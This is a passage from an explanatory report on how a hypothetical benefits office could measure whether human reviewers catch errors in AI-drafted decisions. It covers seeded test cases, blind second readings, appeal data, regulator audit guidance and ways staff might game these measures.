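| Seeded errors found | Measured catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 7 | 71% | 36% to 92% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 200 of 250 | 80% | 75% to 84% |

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, the office can be fairly confident that its catch rate on errors like these is above the break-even of 38 per cent. It can't use the same 50 seeds to rank its seven reviewers, because each reviewer would have seen only about seven seeds. At two seeds a day, a test with 50 takes five weeks and one with 250 takes half a year.

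With more seeds, the office would get an answer sooner, but it would also change what it is measuring. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in only 10 per cent of the displays. When the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a T, and gave feedback after each, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, people improved mainly on the one that appeared more often in the extra displays.

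Searching for letters is much simpler than reading a claim. Still, if the invented office seeded only payslips from the wrong month, its reviewers might learn to spot those without getting better at noticing a missing hospital letter. The measured catch rate would overstate how well they catch errors in general. The seeds should match the mix of real mistakes the office has found in other ways, including omissions. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 51 per cent of the planted false positives but only 40 per cent of the false negatives.

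### Seeding without harming anyone

A crime laboratory has shown that an organisation can run hidden tests for years. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center tested its analysts with invented cases. For a drink-driving case, staff bought blood with a known alcohol content, put it in an ordinary police kit, and labelled it with a name from a fake-name website and a made-up Texas driving licence number. The sample then arrived through the police property room like any other.

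Between 2015 and 2018 the centre submitted 973 such samples, and analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. The programme tested forensic work, not the review of AI outputs, and no benefits office appears to have published a comparable test of an AI release gate.

Secrecy matters because people do better when they know someone is testing them. In a 1977 study that Hundl and colleagues cite, laboratories made more errors of both kinds on hidden samples than on declared ones. *Blind testing in firearms* adds that declared tests don't look like routine casework and that researchers have criticised them as too easy.

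The centre also had to keep its invented evidence away from real investigations. Volunteers' fingerprints went into the local database under aliases, and the test cases involved only property and non-violent crimes, because the laboratory searched prints from those crimes only in the local database. An internal database stopped the test DNA from entering the national one.

The invented benefits office would need similar precautions:

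- The test claimant is an invented person, and the file contains no real claimant's data.
- A marker that reviewers cannot see makes the payment and letter systems block the case. The office checks this block before it seeds anything.
- The test team answers the claimant's phone number and post, because a good reviewer may contact the claimant to check a fact.
- The case never reaches other agencies, the office's statistics or the data used to retrain the software.

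Altering a real claimant's draft would make the claimant wait while the office ran its test, and if the block failed, the office would have harmed someone with an error it had made on purpose. Invented cases avoid this, although they are harder to produce and less realistic. Two invented cases a day also take half an hour that reviewers could have spent on real claims.

### What repeated testing does to trust

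Airports have tested security staff in this way for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that projects pictures of bombs, guns and knives onto X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners get feedback on whether they found each one, which they would otherwise hardly ever receive because real threats are rare. Many countries require the system. According to Becker and colleagues, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

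Reviewers in a benefits office may see the same practice as a trap, particularly if a missed seed counts against them. They may warn each other about test cases, or spend so long looking for seeds that real claimants wait. Worse, a reviewer might mistake a real emergency for a test. Seeding could also distort reviewers' view of the software if they blamed it for errors the test team planted.

The office can reduce these risks by telling reviewers that it seeds errors, but not when, and by showing them the answer soon after each one. Revealing a seeded error doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, only the extra displays came with feedback, so the students could tell which ones they were, but they still did better on the rest. The office should use individual misses for training and judge the gate by the team's overall result.

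Reviewers could also help write the seeds. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops where experts checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants often checked every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear role, a meaningful contribution to the work and contact with other reviewers. The workshops did not test seeding, but a monthly meeting about the errors everyone missed would meet some of those wishes.

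### A second decision without the draft

Seeds measure how well reviewers find errors that the test team thought of. To learn how well they find other errors, the office can have a second person decide a sample of real cases without seeing the AI's draft or the first reviewer's decision. The Houston laboratory does this with some firearms evidence. A second examiner studies the same bullets and cartridge cases without seeing the first examiner's notes, and a manager records both conclusions before the two examiners discuss them.

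The sample must include drafts the reviewer released as well as those they changed or refused, because checking only the changed or refused drafts would reveal false overrides but none of the missed errors. Darapaneni and colleagues likewise recommend auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

The invented office already plans 12 second readings a day, six of changed drafts and six of released ones. Over 40 working days, it handles 4,800 refusals and cuts, of which reviewers change 235 and release 4,565. Suppose the second readers find that 144 of the changes were right and 91 were wrong, and also find five errors in 240 released drafts chosen at random.

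Five errors in 240 drafts suggest about 95 in all 4,565 (5 ÷ 240 × 4,565). The original software therefore made about 239 errors, of which reviewers caught 144, or 60 per cent. They wrongly changed 91 of the roughly 4,560 correct drafts, or 2 per cent. The office also learns that about 5 per cent of drafts were wrong before review, which seeding can't show.

The estimate of c is imprecise because it rests on only five errors. The 95 per cent interval for missed errors in the released drafts runs from about 41 to 218, which puts the catch rate between 40 and 78 per cent. Deciding without the draft also takes about 30 minutes instead of 15, so the second readings would take six hours a day. Using both seeds and second readings is a sensible compromise, because seeds provide more errors to count and second readings show whether the seeds resemble real errors.

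The EDPS objects that sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect. With a release gate, the office can avoid this by selecting the sample when the reviewer clicks "release" and holding those drafts until the second reader has finished. The office should also check that the sample includes enough people from smaller groups, because the software may do worse on their cases.

Second readers make mistakes too, so a disagreement should go to a third reviewer, as on the escalation ladder. Two people may agree only because they have read the same faulty file, so for some cases the second reader should check the facts with the claimant. On questions of judgement, such as whether an illness prevents someone from working, two people may reasonably differ. The office should record those cases separately instead of counting them as errors.

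### What appeals reveal

The office can learn about some of the errors its reviewers missed from successful appeals. It cannot use appeals to estimate f when a reviewer changed a correct refusal to a payment, since nobody appeals a payment they were not owed. A claimant may also win with new evidence, in which case the original decision may have been reasonable.

The number of appeals can even fall while the gate gets worse. With a 60 per cent catch rate, the invented office sends out 600 wrong refusals and cuts a year. If one in three of the people affected appeals and every one of them wins, the office loses 200 appeals. Suppose the catch rate then drops to 35 per cent, so 975 wrong decisions go out, but only one person in five appeals because the letter is more confusing. The office now loses 195 appeals, and a manager might conclude that decisions had improved slightly.

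Because many people never appeal, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends considering the number of objections alongside how accessible the procedure is, how long it takes, how often it leads to a correction and whether the same errors recur. The invented office could also phone a random sample of people who did not appeal, explain the decision and offer to look at it again.

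### Clues in everyday records

Some records can show where the gate may be failing, though they can't establish how many errors reviewers catch. The most obvious is review time: if reviewers typically release a draft after four minutes, they can't be doing the 15-minute check. A typical time of 15 minutes is weaker evidence that they are doing it, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else. When reviewers record their own finding before the draft appears, as the review screen described earlier requires, the office can also see how often they abandon that finding after seeing the draft.

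Reviewers who share one list should see a similar mix of cases, so their override counts can be compared. Each of the seven reviewers handles about 343 refusals and cuts in 20 working days. At an override rate of 4.9 per cent, each would change about 17, and with chance variation that number would usually fall between 9 and 25. A reviewer who changed 3 or 35 would stand out, but only seeds or second readings could show whether that reviewer or the others had the better judgement.

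The office should also follow escalated cases until they are resolved. If senior staff return every one with an instruction to release the draft unchanged, reviewers may be escalating trivial questions, or senior staff may not be considering the cases. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend checking afterwards whether reviewers could actually change outcomes.

### The UK regulator's audit measures

Under the ICO's AI audit guidance, organisations should have a written test plan as well as the override log and error tolerances mentioned earlier. The plan should set out the sampling method, sample size and target accuracy, and organisations should report the results to senior management. If another company carries out the reviews, the organisation has to check that the reviews happen at the right stages and follow its instructions.

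The log helps find patterns in what reviewers change. But it doesn't record the errors they miss, so an office that keeps the log perfectly may still not know what share of errors its reviewers catch. The test plan mainly covers the AI system's accuracy and bias. An organisation could therefore follow much of this guidance without learning how well its reviewers find errors.

The ICO comes closest to suggesting a test of this with *mystery shopping*, which it lists as an option, not an expectation. Its brief description is somewhat unclear, but the idea seems to be to supply deliberately misleading information and see whether the reviewer disagrees with the AI. In the invented office, a tester could submit a claim with another invented person's payslip attached. Unlike an error seeded directly into the review queue, this would also test whether the intake staff and the software noticed the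 mismatch.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with experiments. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have heard of automation bias. In an experiment, reviewers work with the system for a set time while researchers measure whether they find its errors. Experiments provide much better evidence, but they take money and expertise, and their results may not apply to another office. Nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests.

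Green similarly complains that policies requiring meaningful oversight provide no standard for deciding whether an arrangement qualifies. Langer and colleagues note that without a standard, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight. The invented office could set its own standard before testing begins. It might require the lower end of the interval for its catch rate to stay above break-even, test every quarter and after each software update, and stop relying on the gate if it fails.

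### How people can game the measures

Managers who want good test results and reviewers who fear bad ones can both improve the results without improving the gate. If the invented office set a target override rate of 5 per cent, reviewers could meet it by changing six drafts a day at random, which would leave more than 11 wrong decisions.

| Measure | How someone could game it | What makes this harder |
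|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reword harmless sentences, or change drafts to reach the expected number | Set no target, and count only changes to the result, amount or reasons |
| Seeded errors | Plant obvious errors, or warn colleagues about test cases | Base seeds on real mistakes, and vary the names, dates and types of error |
| Blind second review | Agree with a colleague to protect them | Use readers from another team, and hide who made the first decision |
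| Appeal outcomes | Make appeals difficult, or settle strong cases before a ruling | Count settlements as corrections, and contact people who did not appeal |
| Time per case | Leave the file open | Compare the time with the documents opened, and never reward speed or slowness |
| Differences between reviewers | Agree informally on a safe number of changes | Compare each reviewer's changes with second readings |
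| Escalated cases | Escalate easy questions, or close difficult ones without an answer | Read the questions and follow each case to its result |
| Override log | Paste the same reason into every entry | Check a sample of reasons against the files |

Most of these safeguards fail if the person responsible for clearing the queue also runs the tests. At the Houston laboratory, the division that prepares the hidden samples is separate from the sections it tests and reports directly to executive management. The EDPS calls for regular external audits of both the human reviewers and the technology. It also describes a proposal for organisations to publish the results when they test their human oversight. If the invented office published its results, welfare advisers could compare its claimed catch rate with the errors they see in their own clients' cases.
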